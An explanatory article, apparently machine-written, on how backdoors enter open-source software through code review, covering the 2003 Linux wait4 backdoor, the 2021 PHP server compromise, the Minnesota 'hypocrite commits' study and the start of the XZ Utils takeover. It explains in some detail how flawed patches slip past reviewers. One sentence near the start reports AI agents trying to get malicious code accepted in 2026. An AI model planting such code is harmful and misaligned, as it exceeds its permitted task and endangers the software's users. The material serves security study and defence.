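# Backdoors assembled from innocuous-looking commits in open-source code review

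## How a change enters open-source software, and what its reviewer sees

Open-source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, anyone may read, copy and change. Much of the world's computing depends on it. The Linux kernel runs most web servers and every Android phone, and according to Cimpanu's *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack* (2021), almost 80% of all websites were using the programming language PHP. Volunteers and company employees, many of whom have never met, keep such projects going by sending in changes, and a much smaller group decides which to accept. This openness also lets a stranger send in a change meant to plant a backdoor, hidden functionality that gives whoever knows its trigger access or powers they should not have.

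Review is the main safeguard between such a change and the users. Someone other than the author reads the change and approves or rejects it, usually judging each proposal on its own against the current code. This per-change review depends heavily on what the change itself shows. In 2020 university researchers sent the Linux kernel small fixes designed to complete security flaws that were already half present in the code. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils, and in 2026 AI agents tried to get malicious code accepted into open-source projects. Following an ordinary change from the person who writes it to the person who runs it helps explain why any of this could work.

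### From the contributor to the repository

Suppose a programmer notices that an open-source image viewer crashes whenever it opens an empty file. The programmer downloads the source code, adds a few lines that check the file's size first, and records the edit as a commit, which is one change to the project's source, stored with an author, a date and a message explaining it. Almost all projects today keep their commits in Git, a program that preserves the code's history so that anyone can look up who changed a line and why.

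A commit's record of who made it is less reliable than it looks. Git stores the author, who wrote the code, separately from the committer, who put it into the repository (Corbet, 2025), and a person can enter any name and email address as the author. These entries can also be wrong by accident. In 2025 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what enters it, found that commits submitted by his colleague Kees Cook named Torvalds as committer, although Torvalds had never committed them in that form. Cook lost access to his kernel.org account until it emerged that he had accidentally mangled the commits with his own tools.

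Next the contributor proposes the change. Linux developers email it as a patch, while PHP and most other projects take pull requests through the website GitHub. Either way, the reviewer gets the message and a diff, which shows the lines the change removes and adds, with a little of the surrounding code. For the empty-file fix, that might be four new lines. The reviewer can open the rest of the program, which the diff leaves out, but a busy reviewer may well never do so.

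The Linux kernel's rules for patches are a good description of per-change review at its most careful. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks contributors to solve one problem per patch and to make each patch "justifiable on its own merits". The description should also stand alone, so that a maintainer (a person with the right to accept changes) doesn't have to dig up earlier versions of the patch to understand the current one. According to *Posting patches*, in the same documentation, even the one-line summary should make the patch's scope clear to a reader with no other context.

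A small patch with a single purpose is far easier to check than a large one with several, and when something breaks, developers can trace the fault to one commit. But the rules also mean that the reviewer judges one patch at a time. A patch may depend on another, provided the contributor notes the dependency in the description. If the contributor leaves it out, the reviewer has to find the connection without help, and the diff may contain no sign of it.

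A kernel reviewer who is satisfied with a patch can add a "Reviewed-by" line to it. By doing so, the reviewer states that the change is worthwhile and has no *known* issues that would count against including it. The line certifies that a competent person examined the patch and found no such issues, but it does not guarantee that none exist.

The patch then passes up through a hierarchy of maintainers. Each part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, has its own maintainer with a separate copy of the source. These maintainers collect patches and ask Torvalds to pull them into the main version. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* reports that Torvalds directly picked 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one older release. For the rest he relied largely on the maintainers below him, who relied in turn on maintainers below them, in what kernel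 developers call a "chain of trust". A typical release has around 13,000 changes, with close to 1,000 a day arriving in the busiest weeks, so it is hard to see how else they could manage. The closest reading of a patch therefore tends to happen low in the chain, while people higher up are often judging the person who sent it.

Fixes also have an easier path than features. The kernel accepts major changes for about two weeks in each development cycle, and for the following six to ten weeks contributors should send only patches that fix problems. PHP's developers must accept a formal proposal before a new feature can be added, but bug fixes don't need one. This is sensible, because simple bug fixes shouldn't require a formal debate, but it also gives an attacker a reason to call a change a fix.

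Many projects also check the change with continuous integration (CI), a set of automated jobs that compile and test the software whenever a change comes in. If the empty-file fix breaks the build or makes an old test fail, CI normally blocks it. Some projects add a short run of fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software large numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, put these runs at around ten minutes and argue that existing CI cannot detect backdoored commits. CI is designed to catch failures, but a well-made backdoor does what its author wanted without crashing anything, and people writing ordinary tests have no reason to include its secret trigger.

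Kernel developers examine pending changes together in one place, a tree named linux-next. It combines the patches waiting for the next release so that testers can try them before they are merged. Its main use is to expose conflicts, as when one patch alters a function that another patch still calls in the old way. Because testers there are looking for conflicts, two patches that combine smoothly to form a backdoor would not draw their attention.

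### From the repository to the user's computer

Once a maintainer has merged the empty-file fix, it is part of the repository, but few users will download it from there. The project periodically publishes a release, commonly as a release tarball, which is a packaged archive of source files with a version number. The tarball often differs from the repository for innocent reasons, although people tend to assume it is a snapshot. Many projects keep a short template in the repository and use a tool to generate from it a long build script, which runs on the compiling machine and determines what goes into the finished program. The maintainer puts the generated script in the tarball for convenience. Anyone comparing the tarball with the repository therefore has to find a bad difference among many expected ones.

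Hardly anyone makes that comparison routinely, and hardly anyone reads a generated build script, which can run to thousands of lines that no human wrote. Binary test data also goes unread. The image viewer's developers will want sample images to test it with, including damaged ones, but when a contributor adds one, the diff typically reports only that a binary file has changed, so a reviewer has no lines to read. The reviewer can ask where the file came from and whether the tests pass, and usually stops there. All of these gaps in review matter in the XZ Utils case.

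The tarball then goes from the project to a Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, whose own maintainers compile it and deliver it to users as an installable package. These maintainers are the last people likely to inspect the source, but it is hard for them to do so. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a distribution maintainer faces many bundled changes at once, sometimes millions of lines, and looks after many other packages. Most users install the compiled program and never see the source code.

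Things can go wrong on this last stretch even when review upstream was perfect. In 2010 and 2011 attackers broke into the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and for several days people downloaded releases with backdoors in them. In the vsFTPd release, anyone who typed a smiley as the user name got full remote control of the machine. Reviewers of the projects' commits could not have caught this, because the attackers had tampered with the release packages instead. Unreviewed code can also get in by accident. In a case reported in February 2026, a developer of the i3 window manager had put example code in a commit message, which reviewers read as explanation. According to Git Rev News' *Edition 133* (2026), the standard tools for applying patches treated the example as part of the change. An unintended pause instruction ended up in the development version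 of Debian.

Several different powers let people change open-source software. Anyone may propose a change, but it has no effect until someone accepts it. People with commit access can put changes into the repository, including their own, and in some projects they can do so before anyone else has read them. Wordfence's *PHP Compromised* (2021) describes the home-grown "karma" system through which PHP used to grant this access, giving contributors rights over particular parts of the project. Publishing releases is a separate power. Whoever assembles the tarball decides what is in it, and can include files that no reviewer has seen. Different people may hold these powers in a large project, but in a small one a single volunteer often holds them all, so an attacker who wins that person's trust or steals their password may not need to fool a reviewer.

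### One missing character: Linux, 2003

The smallest backdoors fit into a change that a reviewer could read in seconds. In 2003 the Linux kernel's developers kept their master copy in BitKeeper, a commercial version control system from Larry McVoy's company BitMover. Some developers refused to use it, so BitMover also published a copy through CVS, an older open-source one. An automated process produced that copy, and nobody was supposed to edit it by hand.

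*BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), a post to the kernel mailing list, includes a log with three odd entries from 4 November under the name of David Miller, a trusted kernel developer who denied making them. The first added two lines and had no message. The second removed 58 lines, and the third put 58 lines back with a note apologizing for having worked on the wrong file.

The two added lines were in the code for wait4, a function that lets a program pause until another has finished. They looked like a safety check that would return an error if a program run by root (the administrator, whose user number is zero) called wait4 with an unusual combination of options. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that the programming language C uses two equals signs to compare values and one to assign a value. The added code used one, so it set the user number to zero instead of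 checking whether it was zero. Any program that called wait4 with those options would gain root's powers and could take over the machine.

Chad Kitching, one of those who answered McVoy on the list, noticed another clue. The next line of the function overwrote the error value, so the "check" could not have reported an error anyway. Still, *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks* (Poulsen, 2003) quotes the security consultant Ryan Russell calling the line "indistinguishable from an accidental bug". A reviewer who spotted the missing character might simply have corrected it and thanked the contributor.

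Every night BitMover's software computed checksums, short fingerprints of the files, for the public CVS tree and for BitMover's own copy, and emailed the staff if they differed. McVoy saw the mismatch on the morning of 5 November. The three entries also lacked the reference that the automated process attached to every genuine change. McVoy had restored the file by the afternoon, which he said was less than 24 hours after the tampering. He reported the incident to the mailing list as an annoyance, before he understood what the lines did. Another developer asked, out of curiosity, to see them. McVoy posted the diff, and 25 minutes later Kitching identified it as an apparent backdoor, which McVoy acknowledged he had missed.

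People disagreed about who deserved credit for catching the backdoor. When a reader of the news site LWN credited the "hundreds of eyeballs" on open-source code, McVoy, posting as lm (2003) in *One attempt thwarted*, called that nonsense and said BitMover had caught it because it trained its engineers to be paranoid. The reader replied that BitMover's engineers were some of those eyeballs, and that others on the list had recognized the backdoor. Both have a point, because the checksum exposed the change and readers on the list worked out what it did. But unlike ordinary reviewers, those readers already knew that somebody had inserted the lines without permission, and McVoy, who also knew this, still did not recognize the backdoor.

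McVoy and Torvalds disagreed about whether the code could have reached users. McVoy thought that a developer working from the CVS copy might have passed it on in a patch. Torvalds said this would not have happened, because changes reached a release either by email or through BitKeeper. He would read any emailed patch to a core file and want an explanation, and BitKeeper users would not have worked from the CVS copy. I mostly agree with Torvalds, since a developer who started from the tampered file would normally have sent only the lines edited after that.

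The exception would be someone who compared it with an older, clean copy. Debian's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2003-1161*, records that no release contained it.

The comparison worked because the attacker had changed the CVS copy directly, leaving a clean original in BitKeeper to compare it against. If a maintainer had accepted the same two lines as a patch, the automated process would have copied them from BitKeeper to CVS and the checksums would have matched.

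### "Fix typo": PHP, 2021

On 28 March 2021, a commit appeared on the PHP project's own Git server under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the language's creator. The developers had no second copy of the code to alert them to the change. The commit message described a minor typo fix, and its title included a tag conventionally used to skip CI for changes too trivial to test. PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reproduced the diff, which added eleven lines to the code that handles compression. These lines checked each incoming web request for a misspelled version of a standard header. If the header's text began with a certain word, PHP would run whatever followed as code, so anyone who knew the word could have run their own code on a website that used this version.

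Any reviewer who read the diff would have seen that it was not a typo fix, and the attacker had made little effort to hide this. The code included a note saying it had been "sold to zerodium", a company that buys security exploits. Zerodium's chief executive denied any involvement, and Wordfence's analysts suspected a prank.

Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main developers, said that the team noticed the commit during routine review after it had gone in. WeLiveSecurity (2021) names three contributors who spotted it and reports that Michael Voříšek asked what the line was for and Jake Birchall replied that it executed code from the header. Popov removed the change about four hours after the commit, according to Secplicity, and revoked Lerdorf's access. About seven hours later, someone added the same code again under Popov's name, in a commit labelled as undoing his removal. Another maintainer,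 Levi Morrison, removed it.

Both copies had reached only the development branch for PHP 8.1, which was due at the end of the year, and no release included them. The maintainers still delayed two upcoming releases by two weeks to check the existing code. In the first announcement, *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021), Nikita Popov suspected a break-in on the server. The project moved to GitHub and required two-factor authentication for those with write access. The access logs later showed that the attacker had instead logged in with working passwords, possibly from a leaked user database, through an old route that Popov had not known was open.

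Neither attacker sought approval, so we can't learn from these cases how often a reviewer would have approved such a change. The PHP commit was also so blatant that catching it is little evidence that subtler ones would be caught, and a backdoor that nobody found would not be on record. In both cases, though, the evidence was all in one place. Kitching needed two lines to recognize the Linux backdoor, and Birchall could explain the PHP one from the diff. Neither had to remember a commit from the previous year, open a test file, or guess what somebody might send next.

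In the 2003 discussion, Theodore Ts'o, a senior kernel developer, warned that someone might instead send Torvalds a subtle patch that claimed to fix a bug but opened a security hole, especially if it was buried among other plausible changes. A sufficiently careful reader could still find that hole in the patch. A more patient attacker could leave part of it in code that reviewers had accepted long before, or spread it over several contributions that are each useful and deserve approval on their own merits, so that no single change contains the whole backdoor.

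## The "hypocrite commits" experiment on the Linux kernel

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tried to show that an attacker could get a security flaw into the Linux kernel without writing most of the flaw. They counted thousands of places in the kernel where a small change might complete a flaw, and a patch of a few lines that looks like an ordinary fix can make that change. Most of their paper analyzes old, accidental mistakes of this kind. They became notorious because they also sent a handful of patches to kernel maintainers under false names to see whether the maintainers would approve them. The experiment was much too small to show whether kernel review works, though some readers took it as proof that it doesn't and the kernel's developers took it as proof that it does.

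### Vulnerabilities with a piece missing

The paper is mainly about a flaw called a use-after-free. A program written in C requests a block of memory, keeps its address in a variable called a pointer, and frees the block when finished. The system can then give the same block to another part of the program. If the program follows an old pointer to the block, it reads or overwrites data that now belongs to that other part. Often the program crashes, but an attacker who can influence what is now in the block may be able to take control of the program. In the kernel, that means control of the whole machine.

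Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, split a use-after-free vulnerability into three conditions: a free, a use, and an order in which the use comes after the free. They call code that meets only some of these conditions an immature vulnerability. The missing condition means there is no bug yet for bug-finding tools to report. If the code uses an object that is not freed too early, a patch can add a premature free that looks like cleanup. If the code frees an object and never uses it again, a patch can add a use, such as an error message that mentions the object. A patch can also change the order, for example by removing a lock that made one piece of code wait for another.

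"On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits" defines a hypocrite commit as a small patch that fixes a minor issue but also adds the missing conditions for a much more serious one. The patch changes fewer than 30 lines and adds no new feature. The minor issue should be real, which makes the patch hard to refuse. A reviewer who checks the patch against its commit message may well find that they match.

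Maintainers could prevent these attacks by fixing immature vulnerabilities before anyone completes them, and Wu and Lu recommend this for the riskiest ones. The kernel developers they consulted said they would not accept preventive patches and would fix code only when it goes wrong. That policy is reasonable because maintainers already receive more patches than they can comfortably read, but it leaves immature vulnerabilities in the kernel for attackers to find.

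### A one-line fix that lasted five years

Wu and Lu's main example is an accidental bug in the code that registers an MDIO bus, a connection through which the kernel configures network hardware. The bug involves reference counting. For many objects, the kernel counts how many parts of the system are still using each one and automatically frees it when the count reaches zero. Each part that raises the count must lower it when it finishes. If one doesn't, the count never reaches zero and the memory is never freed. Such leaks are common. Wu and Lu found 353 patches that fixed them in two years of kernel history.

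The registration function appeared to have a leak of this kind. When registration failed, it printed an error and returned without lowering the reference count. A contributor added one line that lowered it. In the diff, a reviewer would have seen the function now release its reference before returning on failure, as good error handling normally does.

The bug depended on code outside the diff. When registration fails, a separate clean-up function also runs, which uses the bus and then frees it. Before the patch, this was the only free. The added line brought the reference count to zero, so the kernel freed the bus automatically, and the clean-up function then used the freed bus and freed it again. The name of the function on the added line doesn't suggest that it might free anything. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that the line dropped the last reference, that this would free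 the bus, and that other code would free it too.

The flaw stayed in the kernel for five years before it was fixed and listed as CVE-2019-12819 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It probably lasted that long partly because the code runs only after a failure, so ordinary use and tests hardly ever reach it. Unlike the two lines inserted in 2003, this one would have looked correct even to a reviewer who studied it closely.

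Checking such a fix properly means repeating the analysis that its author claims to have done. In a comment on Edge's LWN article *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), wtarreau wrote that Linux would barely have got past its early versions if everyone in the chain had to redo all the analysis. Reviewers therefore take part of a patch's justification on trust, and this usually works well.

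### Counting the accidents

To find out how often small fixes go wrong like this, Wu and Lu collected the kernel vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue for which they could identify both the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it. They report that minor patches introduced 138 of these vulnerabilities, or 9.8%, which implies a total of about 1,400.

All 138 flaws were accidental, and kernel maintainers wrote 37.3% of the patches that introduced them. Maintainers wrote 47.8% of a sample of 500 recent minor patches, so outsiders seem somewhat more likely to introduce a flaw. Even so, reviewers who trusted every maintainer's patch would have missed more than a third of these mistakes.

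The paper also reports more than 6,000 immature use-after-free vulnerabilities, which are candidates found by automated searches. One search found 921 places where the code uses an object and a patch might add a free beforehand. Another found 4,657 places where the code frees an object and a patch might add a use afterwards. A third found 1,085 objects that two pieces of code running at the same time both refer to, so that removing a lock might put the free before the use. These add up to 6,663, which is presumably the source of the "more than 6K" figure. Wu and Lu examined 200 candidates by hand, 100 from each of the first two searches, and picked three for their experiment. They don't report how many of the 200 would have worked, so the number of real opportunities could be far below 6,000.

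Wu and Lu found that Linux maintainers caught only about 19% of use-after-free flaws when the patch involved concurrency, meaning code that can run at the same time as other code. They used kernel history from January 2015 to August 2020 to compare the flaws that maintainers caught during review and kept out with those that got into some branch of the kernel and were discovered later. The catch rate is the first group's share of the total. They calculated separate rates for several features that make a flaw hard to see.

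| What made the flaw hard to see | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Concurrency: two pieces of code can run at the same time | 19.4% |
| Implicit release: a function frees memory without a name that suggests it | 36.3% |
| Aliases: two pointers lead to the same memory | 38.4% |
| Error paths: the code runs only after something has failed | 42.0% |
| Indirect calls: the program picks the function to call while it is running | 5 of 9 cases |
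| Baseline for comparison | 56.6% |

The ordering makes sense. A diff can't show which other code might be running at the same time, and even the people who wrote that code often misjudge this. Implicit release is the problem in the MDIO bus example. Wu and Lu found 457 kernel functions that release memory, and more than half have no word such as "release" or "dealloc" in their names. The figure for indirect calls, 5 of 9, is about the same as the baseline, so there is no sign that indirect calls make a flaw harder to catch, although nine cases are too few to tell.

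Wu and Lu also measured how long each type of flaw survived in the kernel. Only concurrency flaws survived longer than flaws in error paths, even though reviewers caught error-path flaws more often than those involving aliases or implicit release. This is probably because reviewers can read an error path as easily as any other code, but the code almost never runs, so a flaw they miss is rarely exposed.

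These percentages are less reliable than they look. Except for indirect calls, Wu and Lu don't give the number of cases behind each one. They call their figures upper bounds because some flaws that evaded review are still undiscovered and would lower the catch rate if counted. But this holds only if they found every flaw that reviewers had stopped. Those flaws are harder to find than the ones that got into the kernel, which left a commit and usually a later fix. A rejected patch leaves only an email thread, in which the reviewer may never have used the words "use-after-free". If the search missed many of those threads, the real catch rate would be higher than the one Wu and Lu reported.

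A rate calculated from honest mistakes may not apply to an attacker. In *An update on the UMN affair*, Al Viro, a longtime kernel developer posting as viro (2021), scoffed at the idea that being part of a malicious plan would give a patch recognizable features that made it easier to catch. He is right about the code, because the line that freed the MDIO bus would have looked the same to a reviewer whatever its author intended. But an attacker can discard a hundred candidates and send the one that is hardest to follow, which should lower the catch rate. A stranger's patch may also get a closer reading than a maintainer's, which should raise it. Wu and Lu's historical data can't show which effect is larger.

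### The patches of August 2020

For the live test, one researcher chose three immature vulnerabilities within a week and prepared a small, faulty patch for each, changing fewer than five lines. According to Wu and Lu's *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work* (2020), they emailed each patch and, as soon as a maintainer replied that it looked good, revealed the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They said that this worked in all three cases, that maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the patches, and that none of the faulty patches became a commit.

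The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) goes through each of the public email threads. The board consists of ten kernel developers, including Kees Cook and Theodore Ts'o, so it was judging its own community's work. But the university, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), accepted the findings as comprehensive, apart from one missing email address. Both sides agree that the experiment consisted of four patches, one of them valid, sent between 9 and 21 August 2020. The patches came from two Gmail accounts in the names of James Bond and George Acosta.

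The first, *tty/vt: fix a memory leak in con_insert_unipair* (Bond, 2020), claimed to stop a memory leak in the kernel's console code. It came with a report of the leak from Syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer. Wu and Lu expected maintainers to trust such a report, and a reviewer new to this code might have. But the maintainer Jiri Slaby replied seven hours later, and according to the Technical Advisory Board the maintainers quickly recognized the change as invalid. Somebody had sent much the same wrong patch before, and that attempt had inspired a conference talk. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2020), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, remarked on Bond's name ("Nice name...") and suggested adding a comment to the code telling people to leave it alone. He also asked Bond to mark the Syzkaller report as invalid so that it wouldn't keep coming up.

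On the evening of 20 August, George Acosta sent a patch for the driver of an encryption device. If the driver failed to reserve the memory it needed, it disabled the device and returned an error. The patch made it print a message before returning the error. Wu and Lu believed that other code running at the same time might already have freed the device, in which case printing the message would use the device after it was freed. The maintainer accepted the patch about a week later. Wu and Lu then asked about the change and heard it was fine.

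The patch to the kernel's cavium/nitrox driver was meant to plant a bug but turned out to be correct. Kroah-Hartman (2021) explained in *Revert "crypto: cavium/nitrox"* that its author had misunderstood how the kernel manages devices of this type. Kroah-Hartman reverted the patch in April 2021 only because the kernel doesn't knowingly accept anonymous contributions.

Half an hour after the encryption patch, Acosta sent another, which really was faulty. A reviewer spotted the error within five hours and explained how to fix it, but Acosta never followed up. The Technical Advisory Board was particularly bitter about this exchange because the reviewer had taken Acosta for a beginner and was trying to teach him. James Bond sent the last patch in the early hours of 21 August. The driver's maintainer replied six days later that it was incorrect and suggested a different approach. Bond agreed and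 apologized for bothering everyone.

A fifth patch, from 4 August, is often counted with these. Wu and Lu said it was a genuine fix from another project, which they had sent under the Bond name by accident because their computer was still set up for the experiment. The board found evidence supporting this, including an earlier version of the same fix under a real name. By the time the responsible maintainer reached the patch a few weeks later, kernel developers knew the name was false, and the patch was ignored.

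The board's account is hard to reconcile with the paper. Wu and Lu describe what they did after a maintainer had approved a patch, then say that maintainers in all three cases confirmed they would not go ahead with it, which suggests that all three patches had passed review. According to the board, reviewers objected to all three faulty patches, and the only experimental patch that anyone accepted was the harmless error message. The paper presents that message as its first example of a use-after-free, so one of its three demonstrations contained no flaw.

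Wu and Lu were right that no faulty patch became a commit, but a patch they believed to be faulty did, and it stayed in the kernel for about eight months. It did no harm only because they were wrong about the bug, which undermines the claim that the procedure was safe.

### Why the test gives no detection rate

The Technical Advisory Board concluded that developers had "caught, or ignored" all the invalid patches and that the review process had worked as intended. The process did keep the patches out, but *An update on the UMN affair*, which Corbet (2021) wrote for LWN, reports that the planted bug was not always the reason maintainers rejected the three faulty patches. On Slashdot, destinyland quoted the passage in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. Corbet sits on the board himself, so he had no reason to make the reviewers look worse.

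A maintainer can reject a patch because it is unnecessary or takes the wrong approach, without noticing the vulnerability in it. The rejection still protects users at first, but the contributor can fix what the reviewer objected to and resubmit the patch with the vulnerability intact. A detection rate should therefore count only the reviews in which someone found the vulnerability.

Three patches would be too few to measure how often reviewers catch this kind of flaw, even if they had caught it every time. Derek Jones, who writes about the statistics of software engineering, dismissed the sample as too small for any meaningful analysis. If reviewers catch each such patch with probability *p*, and the three reviews are independent, they catch all three with probability *p*³. That is one time in eight at a catch rate of 50%, and 18% of the time at Wu and Lu's baseline of 56.6%. The probability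 falls to 5% only when the catch rate is as low as about 37%. Three catches out of three would therefore be compatible with any process that misses between none and half of such patches.

The sample wasn't random either, because Wu and Lu chose patches whose flaws they thought would be hard to spot. One of the patches happened to repeat a mistake the maintainers already knew about. Wu and Lu also sent no sound patches from equally unknown names for comparison, so there is no way to tell how much of the rejection was due to the flaws and how much to the way any newcomer's patch would have been treated. Viro thought research into what makes reviewers less careful would be very valuable, but that it would need a real experimental design and decently sized datasets. Controlled studies, in which many reviewers read code with known flaws, come closer to that.

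A real attacker could also submit another patch after one fails, as Wu and Lu point out. If the catch rate were 56.6% and each attempt were independent, at least one of five patches would get through 94% of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because maintainers remember who sent them bad patches. By the end of August 2020, a patch from James Bond had no chance, regardless of its contents. But most attackers would choose a less memorable name, and they could get a new email address for free.

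### The ethics dispute and the April ban

Criticism began in November 2020, when Lu shared the paper's abstract on Twitter. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had just accepted the paper. Several researchers objected that Wu and Lu had experimented on maintainers without their consent, and some wrote to the conference on 1 December. Wu and Lu had not consulted the university's ethics board before the experiment because they believed they were studying a process and not people. When they consulted the board after the criticism, it agreed with them and gave them an exemption. In December they apologized for wasting maintainers' time but continued to defend the work.

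In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), rmayr, one of the four researchers who had first raised the concern, argued that research can harm people without injuring them. Rmayr counted wasted time as a harm and said the UMN researchers had deliberately deceived the people whose time they took. Another reader, epa, found it absurd to treat a bad patch like a medical experiment and compared it to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. The reply was that someone senior at the company authorizes those emails, and that employees have usually agreed to such monitoring.

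That reply seems right. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Wu and Lu explained that they hadn't asked for permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout for the patches. This is a real difficulty, but as the reply suggests, they could have asked a few people at the top of the project without telling the reviewers. They later conceded that they should have found community leaders willing to approve the study's goals and methods beforehand.

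Kernel developers mostly paid no attention until April 2021, when a different set of patches provoked them. On 6 April Aditya Pakki, another member of the Minnesota group, sent five patches under his own name. One changed the authorization code of NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One developer questioned it the next day, and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending patches he knew were invalid, and accused his professor of "playing around with the review process" to get a paper out of it. Pakki answered that the patches came from a new program he had written to find bugs automatically, and that the program obviously wasn't very good yet.

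Kroah-Hartman didn't believe him. Edge reported that he told maintainers to reject anything from a University of Minnesota address by default and prepared to revert 190 of the university's earlier commits, with 68 more to examine by hand. Viro (2021) called part of this instruction nonsense, because someone there might still send a fix along with an analysis of a real bug.

Pakki had been telling the truth. The university, the Technical Advisory Board and Corbet all concluded that his April patches, although poor, were sent in good faith and had nothing to do with the experiment. On 22 April, two days after the accusation, Cook (2021) wrote for the board that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith. Pavel Machek (2021), another developer, later asked whether the kernel community owed the researchers an apology. Cook (2021) left that question to Kroah-Hartman,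 but agreed that the announcement of the reverts should have distinguished deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

The mistake is understandable. After the experiment became public, the group sent nothing for months, and then it sent bad patches. A clumsy fix and a malicious one can look identical to an outsider. Wu and Lu had set out to exploit that similarity, and their own colleague was the first person to suffer from it.

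The researchers apologized publicly on 24 April. According to Slashdot's *Greg Kroah-Hartman Rejects Apology from University of Minnesota Researchers*, Kroah-Hartman replied that there was nothing further to discuss until the university met the Linux Foundation's demands, which included full disclosure of the faulty patches and withdrawal of the paper. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew it from the conference on 26 April, writing that they didn't want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others take it as a model. The next day they published the details of the patches, after asking the maintainers involved for consent.

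### What the re-review found

Meanwhile, kernel developers had started re-reading everything the Minnesota researchers had ever contributed. According to Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, more than 80 of them took part. The Technical Advisory Board published the results for 435 commits. Reviewers judged 349 of them correct and 39 incorrect and still in need of fixing. Another 25 had been incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or removed them. Of the rest, 12 affected code that was no longer in the kernel, 9 dated from before the research group existed, and 1 was a faulty commit whose author had asked for its removal.

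The 39 commits that the board's list marks for removal appear to include the harmless error message from the experiment. Excluding it and adding the commits that had already been fixed or withdrawn gives 64 flawed commits, about 15% of the total. Maintainers had reviewed and accepted all 64, which came from people trying to help.

This re-review of old commits is better evidence about code review than the experiment itself, because it covers hundreds of patches instead of four. The board's list includes many small fixes for leaked memory or unbalanced reference counts, the sort of change that Wu and Lu worried about. Mistakes in such patches can last a long time. Other developers had found 25 of the 64 in the normal course of their work, but most of the rest came to light only because dozens of people had reason to be suspicious and rechecked old commits.

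The 15% figure doesn't measure how often kernel review fails. A flawed commit is not necessarily a vulnerability, and many of these affected the handling of errors that rarely occur. The patches also came from one group, which relied heavily on automated tools. Corbet noted that almost all of them addressed a real problem, however obscure, and once developers had calmed down, few wanted to remove fixes that worked. Kroah-Hartman eventually reverted 37 of the patches.

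The ban would not have stopped the experiment, because it applied to university addresses and the experimental patches had come from Gmail. Wu and Lu's proposal that contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose had a similar weakness. Every kernel contributor already has to sign a legal statement about the origin of the work, and Wu and Lu had signed it as James Bond and George Acosta. They also suggested that projects verify contributors' identities, which would be harder to get around but would shut out many honest people who prefer not to use their real names.

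Many maintainers probably reacted more like Guenter Roeck, who told Lu that he was now much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people he didn't know. That reluctance would hinder an attacker who sends a three-line patch from a new email address, but it would do little to stop one willing to spend a couple of years sending good patches first.

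## XZ Utils: how an attacker became a maintainer

A person or group using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils for more than two years, became one of its two maintainers, and published a release containing a backdoor in February 2024. By then Jia Tan could change the project without anyone's approval. The early patches gave a reviewer little to object to, so the important decision, which fell to one overworked volunteer, was whether to trust the person sending them.

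### A compression library inside the login program

XZ Utils is file compression software. Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed its file format with a few others between 2005 and 2008 and has maintained the software without pay since 2009. It compresses well, and *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer et al., 2024) lists the Linux kernel and the package installers dpkg and rpm among the software that uses it. But few people worked on it. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) puts the number of active members in the project's chat channel at around ten.

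XZ Utils does most of its work in liblzma, a library that other programs can also load and run as part of themselves. The attacker targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. OpenSSH's own version of sshd doesn't use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it was ready. To do this, the modified sshd loaded systemd's library, which in turn loaded liblzma.

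On those distributions, a compression library ran inside sshd, the program that authenticates logins. The distributions had added this connection themselves, so neither OpenSSH's developers nor Collin would have seen it by reading their own code. Arch Linux and Gentoo didn't modify sshd this way.

### Useful patches and impatient users

Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, reconstructed the takeover in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024). Jia Tan's first patch, sent to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for a build problem. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first commit recorded under Jia Tan's email address. The commit made the library check for missing values before using them.

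On 19 April Jia Tan proposed a feature for converting compression settings to and from text. Eight days later someone calling himself Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that, at its current pace, users would wait years for the feature. Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by then. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, reproduces six such messages from Kumar over the next two months.

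A second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked on 19 May whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin replied the same day and apologized for his slowness. He said his resources were too limited and something had to change in the long term. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future.

On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, and that the current one had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin answered the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but his "ability to care" had been fairly limited, mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He mentioned Jia Tan again and pointed out that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Kumar replied a week later that Collin was choking his repository.

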